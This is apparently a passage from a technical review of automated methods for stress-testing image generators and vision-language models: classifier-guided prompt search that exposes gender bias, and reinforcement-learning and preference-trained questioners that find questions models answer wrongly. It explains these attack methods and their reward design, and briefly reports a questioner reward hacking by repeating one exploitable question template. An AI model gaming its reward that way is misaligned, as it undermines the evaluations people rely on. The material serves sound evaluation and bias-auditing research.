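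In their follow-up, Sagar and colleagues replaced the fixed templates with prompts written by GPT-4o, which raised the number of different words from 61 to 1,310. They also replaced the raters with GPT-4o, but they instructed it to score how poorly a picture matched its text, so this reward has the same weakness as the CLIP reward.

A gender classifier would provide a more direct reward, such as 1 for a man and 0 for a woman. A single reward gives almost no information about a prompt, but if the agent keeps returning to a combination, its average reward there approaches the true share of men, apart from the classifier's errors. The agent therefore does not need 85 pictures at every step. To find prompts that favour women, the tester would run the search again with the rewards swapped.

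### Steering a language model towards biased prompts

In *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search*, Plitsis, Bouritsas and colleagues (2026) target one gender at a time in this way, but without training an agent. In their method, Bias-Guided Prompt Search, a language model writes a prompt a word or part of a word at a time, and classifiers steer its choices. The search can use any wording the language model might produce, so it is not limited to a list of 27 combinations.

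The researchers tell the language model, Mistral 7B, to write a prompt for a photo of a person without mentioning gender. The search then looks for the prompt s with the highest value of

J(a, s) = log P(s) + λ · log( (1/K) · Σᵢ P(A = a | noiseᵢ, s) )

P(s) is the probability the language model assigns to the prompt, and including it keeps the wording natural. A is the perceived gender of the person in the picture, and a is the gender the search targets. The sum runs over K samples of random noise, so a prompt scores well only if it tends to produce that gender across several generated images. The experiments on Stable Diffusion 1.5 used K = 10.

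The weight λ sets how far the search trades natural wording for stronger bias. If a new phrase doubles the average probability of a man, it can be up to 2^λ times less likely as language and still raise the score. That is about 1,000 times for λ = 10 and 10³⁰ times for λ = 100. The wording stays coherent even at λ = 100, partly because the search considers only continuations the language model proposes.

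#### The beam search

A beam search extends several unfinished prompts in parallel, in this case ten. At each step it considers 100 extended versions, scores them with the formula and keeps the best ten. It stops when the prompts are complete or reach 20 tokens (words or parts of words). To avoid getting the same prompt every time, the researchers choose the first token at random according to the language model's probabilities and add some randomness to later steps.

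Finishing ten pictures for each of the 100 versions would be very slow, so the classifiers use the diffusion model's internal activations halfway through denoising, and the method reuses the half-finished pictures. A full prompt still needs about 20,000 evaluations of the diffusion network, which take 2.4 minutes on an Nvidia H100 processor, and a set of 100 prompts takes two to four hours. Because the method needs internal activations, an outside auditor could not use it on a commercial generator that returns only finished pictures.

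#### Results on ordinary and debiased models

Plitsis and colleagues generated 100 prompts per condition, removed those that revealed the person's gender, made ten new images for each remaining prompt, and labelled the images with a separate classifier. They tested Stable Diffusion 1.5 and two versions that other researchers had altered to reduce bias. One has a fine-tuned text encoder, and the other uses DiffLens, a method that corrects the model during image generation. The table gives the percentage of images showing the gender each search targeted.

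| Source of prompts | Men, original | Men, fine-tuned | Men, DiffLens | Women, original | Women, fine-tuned | Women, DiffLens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 53 | 49 | 31 | 47 | 51 | 69 |
| Language model alone | 69 | 59 | 44 | 27 | 36 | 56 |
| Language model told to bias | 85 | 73 | 46 | 46 | 41 | 65 |
| Search, λ = 10 | 76 | 64 | 45 | 43 | 42 | 67 |
| Search, λ = 100 | 91 | 76 | 67 | 66 | 42 | 71 |

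On the original model, the search raised the share of men to 91%, compared with 53% for prompts written by people. Most of this gap arises because the human-written prompts cover some occupations that lean towards men and others that lean towards women, which cancel out in the average. A fairer comparison is with a language model that the researchers simply asked to bias the pictures subtly towards men. It reached 85% (±5 points), compared with 91% (±3 points) for the search. The difference was clearer when the search aimed for women, with 66% against 46%.

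The results on the debiased models are mixed. On the DiffLens version, the search found prompts that produced 67% men, well above the 46% from the instructed language model's prompts. On the fine-tuned version, it reached 76%, barely above the instructed model's 73%. It failed to find prompts favouring women on that version, reaching only 42% women compared with 51% from human-written prompts. The balanced result on human-written prompts still hid the fine-tuned version's bias, but the instructed language model's prompts were enough to reveal it.

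Race was harder to shift. On the original model, the search raised the share of Black people to 27%, from 10% with human-written prompts, but on both debiased versions it produced fewer Black people than the human-written prompts did. The method worked better for age, raising the share of old people to 49%, from 19% with the language model alone.

Among newer generators, the search did better than the instructed language model on SDXL, reaching 95% men and 83% women against 90% and 50%. On Flux and Stable Diffusion 3.5, the instructed language model did better in both directions. On Flux, for example, it reached 81% men, while the best setting of the search reached 68%. To save computation, Plitsis and colleagues scored each candidate on these two generators with a single noise sample (K = 1), which they suggest may have weakened the search.

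#### Small changes of wording

The search also identifies words associated with the bias. Plitsis and colleagues report that adding "with intense focus" to a prompt about a scientist raised the share of men from 65% to 95%. For artists, "focusing intently" raised it from 58% to 79%, while "ethereally beautiful" produced 84% women. Mentions of computers, screens and saxophones tended to produce images of men, while libraries, gardens and the word "cozy" tended to produce images of women. In the prompts meant to produce men, the search mostly added words that the language model had not used on its own.

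*Aligned but Stereotypical?* (2025) gives independent evidence that the detail in a prompt affects social bias. It found that demographic skew increased as prompts became more complex, and that the skew was stronger in generators built on language models than in conventional ones.

Individual examples are less reliable than the averages because most are based on about ten pictures. The paper lists a medical professional "holding a stethoscope" as a prompt that favours men, with 67% men, and a nearly identical prompt, "holding a clipboard", as one that favours women, with 70% women. These percentages are consistent with 6 men out of 9 pictures and 7 women out of 10. If both prompts produced men half the time, samples of this size would still differ by at least that much in about 14% of comparisons. The prompt for a violinist in a sunlit studio, with 56% women, appears in both the list of prompts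 that favour women and the list of balanced prompts.

These results also make Sagar and colleagues' choice of the artist as the main failure look doubtful. With prompts from the language model alone, Stable Diffusion 1.5 drew 69% men for scientists and 62% for artists. If their agent had been following the gender skew, it would more likely have chosen scientists, although the prompts and model version differed slightly.

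#### Prompts that give the answer away

The easiest way to get pictures of women is to ask for a woman, so a search for biased prompts is pushed toward prompts that reveal the gender. At λ = 10, at most 2% of the prompts for the original model did so. At λ = 100, 17% did when the search aimed for men and 16% when it aimed for women. On SDXL, the setting that produced 83% women also produced 36% gender-revealing prompts. The researchers removed these prompts before measuring the shares, so they wasted computing time but did not count toward the results.

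Some hints of gender are harder to filter out. One of the paper's showcase prompts about a doctor contains the word "her", and another describes an engineer in a red dress with a pearl accessory. Whether a picture of a woman is a failure in the second case depends on the share of women the tester expects from that description. If the tester expects 50% women for every prompt, the search can succeed by describing clothes that mostly women wear.

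The prompts also become less like something a user would type. GPT-5 rated the plausibility of human-written prompts at 3.80 on average, compared with 2.82 for the search at λ = 10 and 2.60 at λ = 100. Plitsis and colleagues tested one alternative, PEZ, which adjusts the prompt by following the classifier's gradient. It did much worse, producing strings such as "nurse kerala matplotlib tbody", and more than 90% of its prompts revealed the gender.

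The search kept producing varied prompts as its reward was weighted more heavily, unlike the agents that settled on one successful question. At λ = 100, its prompts shared fewer phrases with one another than the prompts the language model wrote alone did. Each prompt starts from a random first token, so an earlier success does not make the same wording more likely.

In a small trial they describe as preliminary, the researchers trained the fine-tuned version further on prompts from the search. New searches at λ = 100 then reached only 47% men, compared with 71% for a version trained on ordinary occupation prompts.

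### Reinforcement learning and bias since 2024

Little work published since 2024 uses reinforcement learning to search for social bias. *HoloFair* (2026) instead uses it to train image generators to be fairer.

The closest recent work, *DeepBias* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), tests vision-language models. It uses direct preference optimisation to train a language model to write questions about pictures of people. This method takes pairs of the language model's own questions and makes the one that exposed the target model more likely and the other less likely. Like reinforcement learning, it learns from the target model's answers, but it uses finished pairs instead of a numerical reward for each action.

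Each question asks for a judgement that the picture doesn't support, such as whether the person in it has difficulty learning new technology. The target model can answer yes, no or "cannot determine", and only the last counts as unbiased. After two rounds of training, a separate language model, which receives no training, rewrites each question three times in response to the target's answers.

Li and colleagues tried this on three open VLMs with questions about age. Initially, the models gave the "cannot determine" answer 90.5% of the time on average. Training the question writer lowered this to 81.8%, and then rewriting the questions lowered it to 46.0%. Rewriting the questions without this training lowered it from 90.5% to 70.0%. Training therefore had a modest effect on its own but made the later rewriting more effective. The full procedure took about 176 hours of processing on Nvidia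 RTX 3090 cards for one target model.

These figures measure how readily a model makes unfounded guesses, not whether it treats groups differently. A model that answers "no" for every person gets the worst possible score even though it treats young and old alike. Li and colleagues already pair each question about age with three pictures of people of different ages. Counting how often the answer changes between those pictures would show whether age affects it, without new data.

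## Training a model to write questions that a vision-language model gets wrong

In an April 2026 study, Jain and colleagues used a numerical reward to train a VLM, which they call the questioner, that can ask anything about a photograph. The question writer in *DeepBias*, by contrast, learned from pairs of its own questions and asked only for judgements about people. Given a photograph, the questioner writes a question, such as how many windows a bus has. The target model sees the same photograph and answers. Another VLM, the judge, then checks whether the question makes sense for the photograph and whether the answer is wrong.

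The experiments used 1,000 photographs of everyday scenes from COCO, a public dataset. The questioners and targets came from Qwen, Alibaba's family of open models. The questioners had 3 or 7 billion parameters, and the targets had 3, 7 or 8 billion. In the main experiment both were Qwen2.5-VL-3B, so one copy of the model learned to find the weaknesses of another.

The questions are new, so nobody has written down the right answers, and the judge has to work them out from the photograph. *Tempo-Zero* (2026), which trains a model to ask and answer questions about videos, avoids this problem by generating the videos with computer programs and taking the right answers from the record of what each program did. That works only for scenes a program can generate, but Jain and colleagues wanted to test models on real photographs.

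### The reward for a question

In outline, the reward for a question is

R = failure + semantic diversity + lexical diversity − penalty

The failure term rewards the questioner when the target answers a valid question wrongly. The semantic term gives a higher reward for a question whose meaning differs from that of other questions. The lexical term gives a higher reward when few other questions start with the same two tokens, such as "How many" or "What color". The penalty applies when the judge finds the question invalid, for instance because it is about something that the photograph doesn't show.

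Researchers had already trained questioners to produce practice material for the model that answers. *VisPlay* (2025), which Jain and colleagues cite, also rewards questions for being difficult and varied and filters out malformed ones. But a good practice question is not always a good test question. In *V-Zero* (2026), part of the questioner's reward is min(c, 1 − c), where c is the answering model's confidence. This part is largest, at 0.5, when the model is 50% confident, and falls to 0.05 when it is 95% confident. The questioner therefore gets little of this reward for finding confident mistakes, which matter most to a tester. Jain and colleagues instead reward the questioner directly for wrong answers.

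### Group relative policy optimisation

The reward scores a finished question, but the questioner writes one token at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token and samples one. Training has to turn the single score into many small changes to these probabilities.

The algorithm also needs a baseline to compare each score with. A reward of 1.2 is excellent on a photograph where most questions fail to fool the target, but ordinary on one where nearly every question fools it. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm, trains an additional network, the value network, to predict how much reward to expect. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a variant without a value network, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), to train a language model on mathematics. In GRPO, the model writes several outputs for the same prompt,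 and the algorithm compares each output's score with those of the rest of the group. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that omitting the value network saves memory, but that GRPO often needs many more samples per prompt because a score is only meaningful relative to the others in its group.

The comparison produces a number called the advantage. For output i in the group,

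Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

The algorithm makes a question's tokens more likely if its advantage is positive, meaning the question did better than the group's average, and less likely if its advantage is negative. Every token in a question shares the same advantage, so the algorithm needs many questions to learn which words make a question work.

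#### Four questions about one photograph

As an invented example, suppose the photograph shows a cyclist beside a bus, and the questioner writes four questions about it. A question the vision-language model gets wrong receives a reward of 1, each diversity bonus is at most 0.3, and an invalid question receives a penalty of 1.

| Question | Outcome | Failure | Semantic bonus | Lexical bonus | Penalty | Reward | Advantage |
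|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is the cyclist carrying? | Wrong answer | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 1.6 | 1.09 |
| How many windows does the bus have? | Wrong answer | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 1.2 | 0.65 |
| What colour is the bus? | Right answer | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.4 | −0.22 |
| How many passengers got off at the last stop? | Invalid question | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | −0.8 | −1.53 |

The mean reward is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.92, so the advantage of the cyclist question is (1.6 − 0.6) / 0.92 = 1.09. The target answered both of the top questions incorrectly, but the algorithm reinforces the cyclist question more because it is less like the others. Without the diversity bonuses, the rewards would be 1, 1, 0 and −1, and the top two questions would have the same advantage, 0.90. Training would then not favour a new kind of question over another one about counting.

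#### The probability ratio

The algorithm usually makes several small updates from one batch of questions. After the first update, the questioner is no longer quite the model that wrote them. As *Geometric-Mean Policy Optimization* (2025) explains, GRPO corrects for this by weighting each advantage by a ratio:

ρ = (probability of the token under the current policy) / (probability of the token under the old policy)

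If the old policy gave the word "cyclist" a probability of 0.10 and the current one gives it 0.12, the ratio is 1.2. For each token, the algorithm then tries to increase

min( ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − δ, 1 + δ) · A )

The clip function keeps the ratio between 1 − δ and 1 + δ. With δ at 0.2, raising the probability of "cyclist" from 0.10 increases this quantity only until the probability reaches 0.12. This limit prevents one question that scores well by luck from changing the model too much. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives the full formula, which also subtracts a penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the model.

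Jain and colleagues' paper inverts the ratio, putting the old policy in the numerator. As printed, their formula would make successful questions less likely. Their failure rate rose during training, so the mistake is probably in the paper, not the code.

#### A side effect of the standard deviation

Dividing by the standard deviation gives more weight to groups whose rewards are nearly equal. *What Broke & Why* (2026) illustrates this with a group of eight outputs in which seven get one reward and the eighth gets another. If the rewards are 1 and 0, the standard deviation is 0.33, so dividing by it triples the advantages. In a group split four to four, the standard deviation is 0.5, so dividing only doubles them.

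The effect can be larger for a questioner, because the diversity bonuses vary even when the outcomes don't. Suppose all four questions fool the target and receive rewards of 1.1, 1.2, 1.2 and 1.3. Their advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41, so a difference of 0.2 in bonuses affects the policy as much as the difference between success and failure does on other photographs. The advantages would be the same if the target answered all four correctly and the rewards were 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3. When all the questions about a photograph succeed, or all fail, the questioner therefore learns only to make its questions more varied.

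*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) proposes leaving out the division, along with a second division, by the length of the output, which reduces the penalty for long failures. On mathematics problems, the two changes made a model's wrong answers much shorter. Jain and colleagues found that their questions grew more complicated during training. If they kept the division by length, it may have contributed to this by penalizing long, unsuccessful questions less.

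### How often the target failed

The vision-language model got 47.58% of the trained questioner's questions wrong, compared with 32.20% for the same questioner without training and 39.89% for the best of the simpler methods. When Jain and colleagues gave the questioner supervised training on example questions before the reinforcement learning, the rate rose to 50.73%. A separate study with human raters supported the ranking of the methods.

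Of the simpler methods, expert iteration is the most similar to GRPO because it also learns from the target's answers. The questioner writes a batch of questions, trains to imitate those that succeed, and repeats. It learns nothing from the questions it discards, whereas GRPO uses negative advantages to make bad questions less likely. With the same 3B model as questioner and target, expert iteration reached a failure rate of 38.36%.

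The GRPO questioner also wrote more invalid questions. The judge accepted 83.44% of its questions, compared with 88.37% for expert iteration. If the failure rates count only valid questions, the GRPO questioner produces about 40 usable failures per 100 questions written and expert iteration about 34. GRPO's lead is then about 6 points, rather than the 9 points between the failure rates.

### What happens without the diversity terms

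Jain and colleagues removed parts of the reward one at a time (an ablation). The questioner trained without either diversity term produced the highest failure rate in the study, 66.70%. In the table, lexical diversity measures the range of question types, and semantic diversity the range of meanings.

| Reward | Valid questions (%) | Failure rate (%) | Semantic diversity | Lexical diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
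| Failure and penalty only | 89.67 | 66.70 | 59.29 | 0.16 |
| With the semantic term | 87.18 | 56.54 | 68.48 | 0.19 |
| With both diversity terms (full reward) | 83.44 | 47.58 | 64.96 | 0.53 |
| Full reward without the penalty | 75.82 | 47.47 | 63.25 | 0.56 |

Each diversity term lowered the failure rate by about 10 points. Without these terms, the questioner settled on a few templates, such as questions starting with "How many", that exploited a known weakness of the target. Jain and colleagues call this reward hacking. The repeated questions may well have exposed real mistakes, so the judge's verdicts were not necessarily wrong. But the reward did not encourage the questioner to find different kinds of failure, which the researchers also wanted.

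The questioner with the worst coverage had the highest failure rate, 19 points above that of the questioner trained on the full reward. This shows that two searches can't be ranked by failure rate unless they are equally varied.

In the ablation without diversity terms, the GRPO questioner's questions were about as repetitive as those from expert iteration, which had a lexical diversity of only 0.19. The GRPO questioner's failure rate was 28 points higher than expert iteration's in that comparison, but only 9 points higher once the diversity terms were included. Reinforcement learning was therefore much better at finding questions the model gets wrong, but adding the diversity terms removed most of that lead in exchange for variety. Expert iteration could also aim for variety, for instance by keeping only successful questions that open in different ways. Without such a test, it is hard to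 say how much of the final difference in variety comes from reinforcement learning and how much from the diversity bonuses.

The semantic term raised semantic diversity from 59.29 to 68.48 but did not prevent the repeated templates. Lexical diversity barely changed, since a questioner can write "How many" questions about windows, dogs and umbrellas. The lexical term was also easy to satisfy with small changes. When it used only the first token, the questioner swapped "What" for "How" but kept the same question structure, and lexical diversity stayed at 0.16. Using two tokens raised it to 0.53. With four tokens it fell back to 0.32, probably because small changes of wording are enough to make a longer opening count as new.

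The questioner earned reward for something very close to what these scores measure, so they are not independent evidence of coverage. A higher score also doesn't always mean that the questions test more skills. When the lexical term used three tokens, semantic diversity rose from 64.96 to 82.71, but the number of skills fell from 131 to 102.

Generating four questions per photograph instead of one raised the number of skills from 71 to 153 and lowered the failure rate from 49.41% to 42.79%. Jain and colleagues suggest that once the questioner has covered the obvious weaknesses of a scene, it has to turn to subtler details. Some of the increase in skills may simply be because a larger set of questions usually touches on more skills.

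### How the questions changed during training

Early in training, the questions were direct. Later questions involved finer details and combined several steps. To answer one of them, the target model had to find a traffic light just left of a train and south-west of a stop sign, which meant identifying three kinds of object and working out two spatial relations.

A wrong answer to such a question is difficult to interpret. Jain and colleagues labelled each question with the skills it requires, and the trained questioner's questions needed 3.30 skills on average, compared with 3.10 for a baseline. When the target model fails, any of those skills could be responsible, and so could the wording, because "south-west" has no clear meaning in an ordinary photograph. A developer would need to ask simpler follow-up questions, one about the stop sign and one about left and right, to find out what went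 wrong.

The researchers grouped the skills into broader categories and tracked them through training. Questions about materials and textures remained productive throughout, while those about numbers and actions peaked early and then declined. Questions about cultural symbols and about physical and spatial reasoning appeared late. Jain and colleagues interpret this as a curriculum that the agent discovered for itself, moving away from skills on which the target was more robust.

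The lexical bonus may also explain the decline in number questions. Each new "How many" question reduced the bonus for the next one. The target's weights never changed, so it was as bad at counting at the end of training as at the beginning. Without the bonus, the questioner kept generating "How many" questions to the end, which suggests that the shrinking bonus caused the decline. A drop in one category of questions is therefore not evidence that the target handles that category well.

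### Testing the claim of novelty

The first version of the paper reported 36 novel failure modes. These were skills, such as path tracking, threat assessment and judging which object is most prominent, that appeared in the trained questioner's questions but not in any other method's. In that version, the questioner covered 131 skills, compared with 89 for the supervised baseline.

The revised version reports a much smaller difference. The questioner covered 126 skills and the baselines 99 to 109. The trained questioners found 11 skills that no baseline found and missed 6 that the baselines found, so their combined total was only five higher. Comparing combined totals somewhat favours the baselines, because there were more of them.

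The untrained questioner was the baseline, with 109 skills. Training with the simpler methods did not widen coverage and in some cases narrowed it, while reinforcement learning with diversity bonuses raised the number to 126. That gain is real, but the revised conclusion overstates it by describing it as 16% more "failures" rather than 16% more skills.

A skill count also depends on how finely someone divides the skills. The revised list has separate entries for "Traffic Sign Recognition" and "Sign Recognition", and merging pairs like this could remove several of the 11. Counting combinations of skills, as the first version also did, makes the problem worse. By that count, the trained questioner produced 3,595 more combinations than the supervised baseline, but 131 skills can form about 366,000 sets of three, so almost any unusual question produces a new one.

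A skill that only one method's questions involve is a failure mode only if the target often fails on it. To show that path tracking is a failure mode, a tester would have to write new path-tracking questions, keep their other demands simple, and measure how often the target gets them wrong. In this study, a skill is "novel" if the other methods in the same experiment did not reach it, so the weakness may already have been known.

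### Which failures persist in larger targets

Jain and colleagues trained a separate questioner against each of three targets. The table gives the failure rates for reinforcement learning and expert iteration.

| Questioner | Target | Reinforcement learning (%) | Expert iteration (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 47.58 | 38.36 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 44.55 | 28.73 |
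| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen3-VL-8B | 29.37 | 23.67 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 48.47 | 40.69 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 54.25 | 31.46 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen3-VL-8B | 38.97 | 26.76 |

Reinforcement learning did better in all six pairings, which is stronger evidence for it than the main experiment alone. The table does not support the researchers' claim that its lead grows with the size of the target. With the 3B questioner, the lead was smallest against the largest target, at 5.7 points. With both questioners, it was largest against the 7B target.

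They also report that the failure rate falls as targets get larger. The 8B target was clearly the hardest to fool, but the 7B questioner fooled the 7B target more often than the 3B one. The 8B model also belongs to a newer generation, so its robustness may come from better training rather than its size. The larger questioner did better than the smaller one against all three targets, and against the 8B target it raised the failure rate from 29.37% to 38.97%.

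Some weaknesses appeared in all three targets. On questions involving traffic signs, the 3B, 7B and 8B targets failed 68.8%, 51.1% and 59.0% of the time. On questions about how connectors fit together, they failed 65.1%, 61.1% and 52.8% of the time. Other weaknesses were much weaker in the 8B target. On questions about whether something belongs to a set, the three targets failed 64.8%, 39.4% and 25.7% of the time. According to the first version, the 3B target failed on more than 55% of questions with a negation, and the 8B target failed on less than 8%.

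The first version also lists areas where the 8B target did worse than the 7B target, such as applying specialist knowledge, at 50.0% against 40.9%. Differences of this size should be treated with caution because the rate for each skill is based on only a small part of the questions. Each target was also tested on questions from a different trained questioner, so the 8B target may have received harder ones.

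### Stronger models

The largest target in the study was a small open model, and Jain and colleagues leave large proprietary models to future work. The method could in principle be used on them, since the questioner needs only the target's answers. In the most similar newer work on such models, researchers train a simpler kind of agent.

In *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) tested the GPT-5 and Gemini 3 series along with open models. Their agent starts from 2,170 existing pairs of pictures and questions with known answers, and chooses from a list of ready-made changes instead of writing new questions. Some changes add irrelevant text, a false lead or an appeal to an expert. Others put stickers around the picture or supply several altered copies of it. Because the changes are supposed to leave the right answer the same, the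 judge has a reference answer, unlike the judge in Jain and colleagues' study.

The agent treats each recipe of changes as a separate option. It favors recipes with a high average reward and gives a bonus to those it has rarely tried, much like the rule in the aviation searches. Most of the search, however, is a broad screening of recipes, with little learning from reward. By default, the program tries each of 1,024 recipes once, on four examples, then uses the learned rule for only 16 more choices. It then tests the best three recipes more thoroughly.

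The changes raised GPT-5.2's rate of hallucination, meaning answers that the picture or the facts do not support, from 28.2% to 34.2%. They raised the rate only slightly more for the smaller, weaker Qwen2.5-VL-7B, one of Jain and colleagues' targets, from 29.8% to 36.5%. The two models' rates before the changes were close partly because the test includes questions that nobody can answer, such as the last digit of pi. Without the changes, GPT-5.2 failed to decline 85.5% of these and the Qwen model 88.0%. Zhou and colleagues warn that the hallucination rate counts against models that write long answers, since a single unsupported detail makes the whole answer a failure.

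*VisionPsy-Nano* (2026) describes a search that uses a strong questioner without training it. Qwen3.6-27B, a VLM with 27 billion parameters, looks for mistakes by a small model that runs on a phone or similar device. The program draws more pictures from sources where the small model has often failed, but it spreads 35% of the sampling weight evenly over all sources. After each round, the large model groups the new failures and updates a list of weaknesses. The sampling rule and the list provide variety, so there is no reward to balance. Jain and colleagues' results suggest that a more capable questioner helps, but this approach needs one much stronger than the target, which the developer of a leading model may not have.

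Hand-written tests confirm that the strongest models still fail at some simple tasks. *Blind-Spots-Bench* (Santelmo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) contains 235 tasks that looked easy for people, collected from students on an AI course. Closed frontier models scored up to about 10 points higher than open models with similar scores on existing benchmarks, but some tasks were difficult for every model.

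*Test-Time Hinting for Black-Box Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives some reason to expect that some failures found in one model will also appear in another. For pairs of frontier VLMs, both models failed on 32–37% of the questions that at least one got wrong. If the two models make the same number of mistakes, they share about half of them. When both failed, GPT-5 put the two failures in the same category 71–76% of the time, though some of this agreement would arise by chance because the categories were unequal in size.

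Those pairs were all frontier models, and a 3B model may fail for different reasons. The fall in negation errors from over 55% to under 8% shows that a weakness in a small model can mostly disappear in a better one. A quick first test would be to give a frontier model the questions that the 3B target got wrong and count how many it also gets wrong, before training a new questioner against it.

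## Combining question templates with preference training

*FuzzingRL* (Xu et al., 2026) trained a question generator against one VLM, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, and then tested other models with its questions. Xu and colleagues specified which ability each question must test and supplied predefined ways to vary it, whereas Jain and colleagues let their questioner ask anything and rewarded it for variety.

### From random input to reworded questions

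The method takes its name from fuzz testing, which finds software bugs by feeding a program large amounts of random or damaged input. Barton Miller, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, coined the term for a class project in 1988. His team ran Unix command-line programs on random input and crashed between 25% and 33% of them. They counted any crash as a failure, so they didn't need to know the correct output.

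Programs often reject purely random input before it reaches the code where the bugs are. Many fuzzers therefore start from a valid file and alter parts of it, so that the program accepts the file but has to handle something unusual. Some also record which parts of the code each input reaches, and keep the inputs that reach new code to alter further.

A VLM that miscounts the cars in a photograph does not crash, so the tester needs a judge to detect the error. A question counts as valid input, like a valid file in software testing, if a person could answer it from the photograph. Code coverage is of little use, because a neural network runs much the same code for every question. Xu and colleagues instead combine 24 abilities with eight ways of varying a question, which gives 192 combinations for each photograph.

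One kind of variation changes the point of reference, so that "Which one is closer to you?" becomes "Which one is closer to the camera?". Another turns a question with two alternatives into a yes/no question. A third adds a hypothetical condition, so that a question about how many cars there are becomes one about how many there would be after adding 20 more like the one on the left. A person who can answer the original question can easily answer the new one.

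### Scoring the candidates

The generator, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, is smaller than the model it targets. Its training starts with supervised learning on example questions. Without this stage it would have nothing to learn from, because every question the untrained model wrote in the researchers' evaluation was unanswerable.

In each later round, the generator writes several candidate questions for the same photograph and ability. A candidate scores −1 if it is unanswerable, 0 if the target answers it correctly and 1 if the target answers it wrongly. The algorithm then trains the generator to prefer the highest-scoring candidate to the lowest-scoring one.

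Suppose the photograph shows a busy street, the ability is counting, and the generator writes four questions:

| Candidate question | Outcome | Score |
|---|---|---|
| How many cars are there? | Right answer | 0 |
| Are there more than six cars? | Right answer | 0 |
| How many cars would there be with 20 more like the one on the left? | Wrong answer | 1 |
| How many cars are in the garage round the corner? | Unanswerable | −1 |

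The pair consists of the last two questions, so the two that the target answered correctly are not used. From this pair, the generator mainly learns to ask about things in the picture. It would learn more about what makes a question hard by comparing the hypothetical question with the plain one. The generator could often miss such comparisons. If 7.75% of questions are unanswerable, as in the trained generator's final test, about 28% of groups of four contain at least one unanswerable question.

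### The preference loss

The training step is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler way of training language models on human preferences. The usual method first trains a separate reward model to predict which answers people prefer, and then uses reinforcement learning to raise the predicted reward without letting the language model drift too far from a reference copy. For a given reward r, the best policy under that restriction is

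π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

Here x is the input, which in this case is the photograph and the requested ability, and y is a question. π_ref is the reference copy, and β sets how strongly the method discourages drift. Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β · log( π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β · log Z(x)

Calculating Z(x) would require a sum over every possible question. But two questions about the same photograph and ability have the same Z(x), so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. Rafailov and colleagues then assume that the probability of preferring one output to another is σ(difference in reward), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). This leads to the DPO loss, the quantity that training makes small:

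L = −E[ log σ( β · log( π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ) − β · log( π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ) ) ]

Here, y_w is the better question, y_l is the worse one, π is the generator in training and E is the average over all pairs. The loss falls as the generator becomes more likely to produce the better question rather than the worse one, compared with the reference copy.

At the start, the generator and the reference copy are identical, so the expression inside σ is 0 and the loss is −log 0.5 = 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the better question and halves that of the worse one, then with β = 1 the expression becomes log 2 + log 2 = 1.39, σ is 0.8 and the loss is 0.22. This pair's weight in further updates, 1 − σ, drops from 0.5 to 0.2. Training therefore concentrates on pairs that the generator still ranks wrongly or ranks correctly by only a small margin.

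The loss uses only the order of the two scores. A pair scoring 1 and −1 counts as much as a pair scoring 1 and 0, and if all the candidates have the same score, there is no pair to train on. GRPO, the algorithm Jain and colleagues used, uses every candidate and the size of the differences between their scores.

### In what sense this is reinforcement learning

Xu and colleagues call their method reinforcement fine-tuning, although Rafailov and colleagues describe DPO as "RL-free". *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) likewise presents DPO as a way to avoid both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning step.

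DPO has the same objective as the reinforcement learning method it replaces, but it normally uses a fixed collection of pairs, so the model does not learn by trying things out. In *FuzzingRL*, the generator writes new questions in every round, the target answers them, and the results determine the next pairs. The procedure as a whole is therefore reinforcement learning in the broad sense of learning by trial and error from a numerical score, although the update within each round is closer to supervised classification. *DeepBias* works similarly, with two rounds of preference training on questions about people.

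### How much the training helped

After four rounds, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-32B on the generated questions had fallen from 86.58% to 65.53%. This drop is the best evidence that the preference training worked, because the generator had already had supervised training and could write answerable questions before the first round.

Xu and colleagues also compare the trained generator with other models at writing questions for GPT-4o to answer. Human annotators judged the answers in this test. The table gives GPT-4o's failure rate when the question writers had examples of the templates and when they did not.

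| Question writer | Without templates (%) | With templates (%) | Unanswerable, with templates (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-11B | 1.00 | 3.61 | 5.23 |
| GPT-4o | 7.59 | 9.62 | 4.75 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 6.71 | 14.67 | 2.33 |
| Trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 31.26 | 34.47 | 7.75 |

The researchers emphasise that training raised the 7B generator's result from 0% to 34.47%. The 0% is a poor baseline because all of the untrained generator's questions were unanswerable, so its failure rate on valid questions is undefined. The 72B model's 14.67% and GPT-4o's 9.62%, both with templates, are fairer comparisons. The templates alone more than doubled the 72B model's result and cut its share of unanswerable questions from 9.33% to 2.33%. The trained generator gained only about 3 points when given the templates again, probably because it had already learned to write that kind of question.

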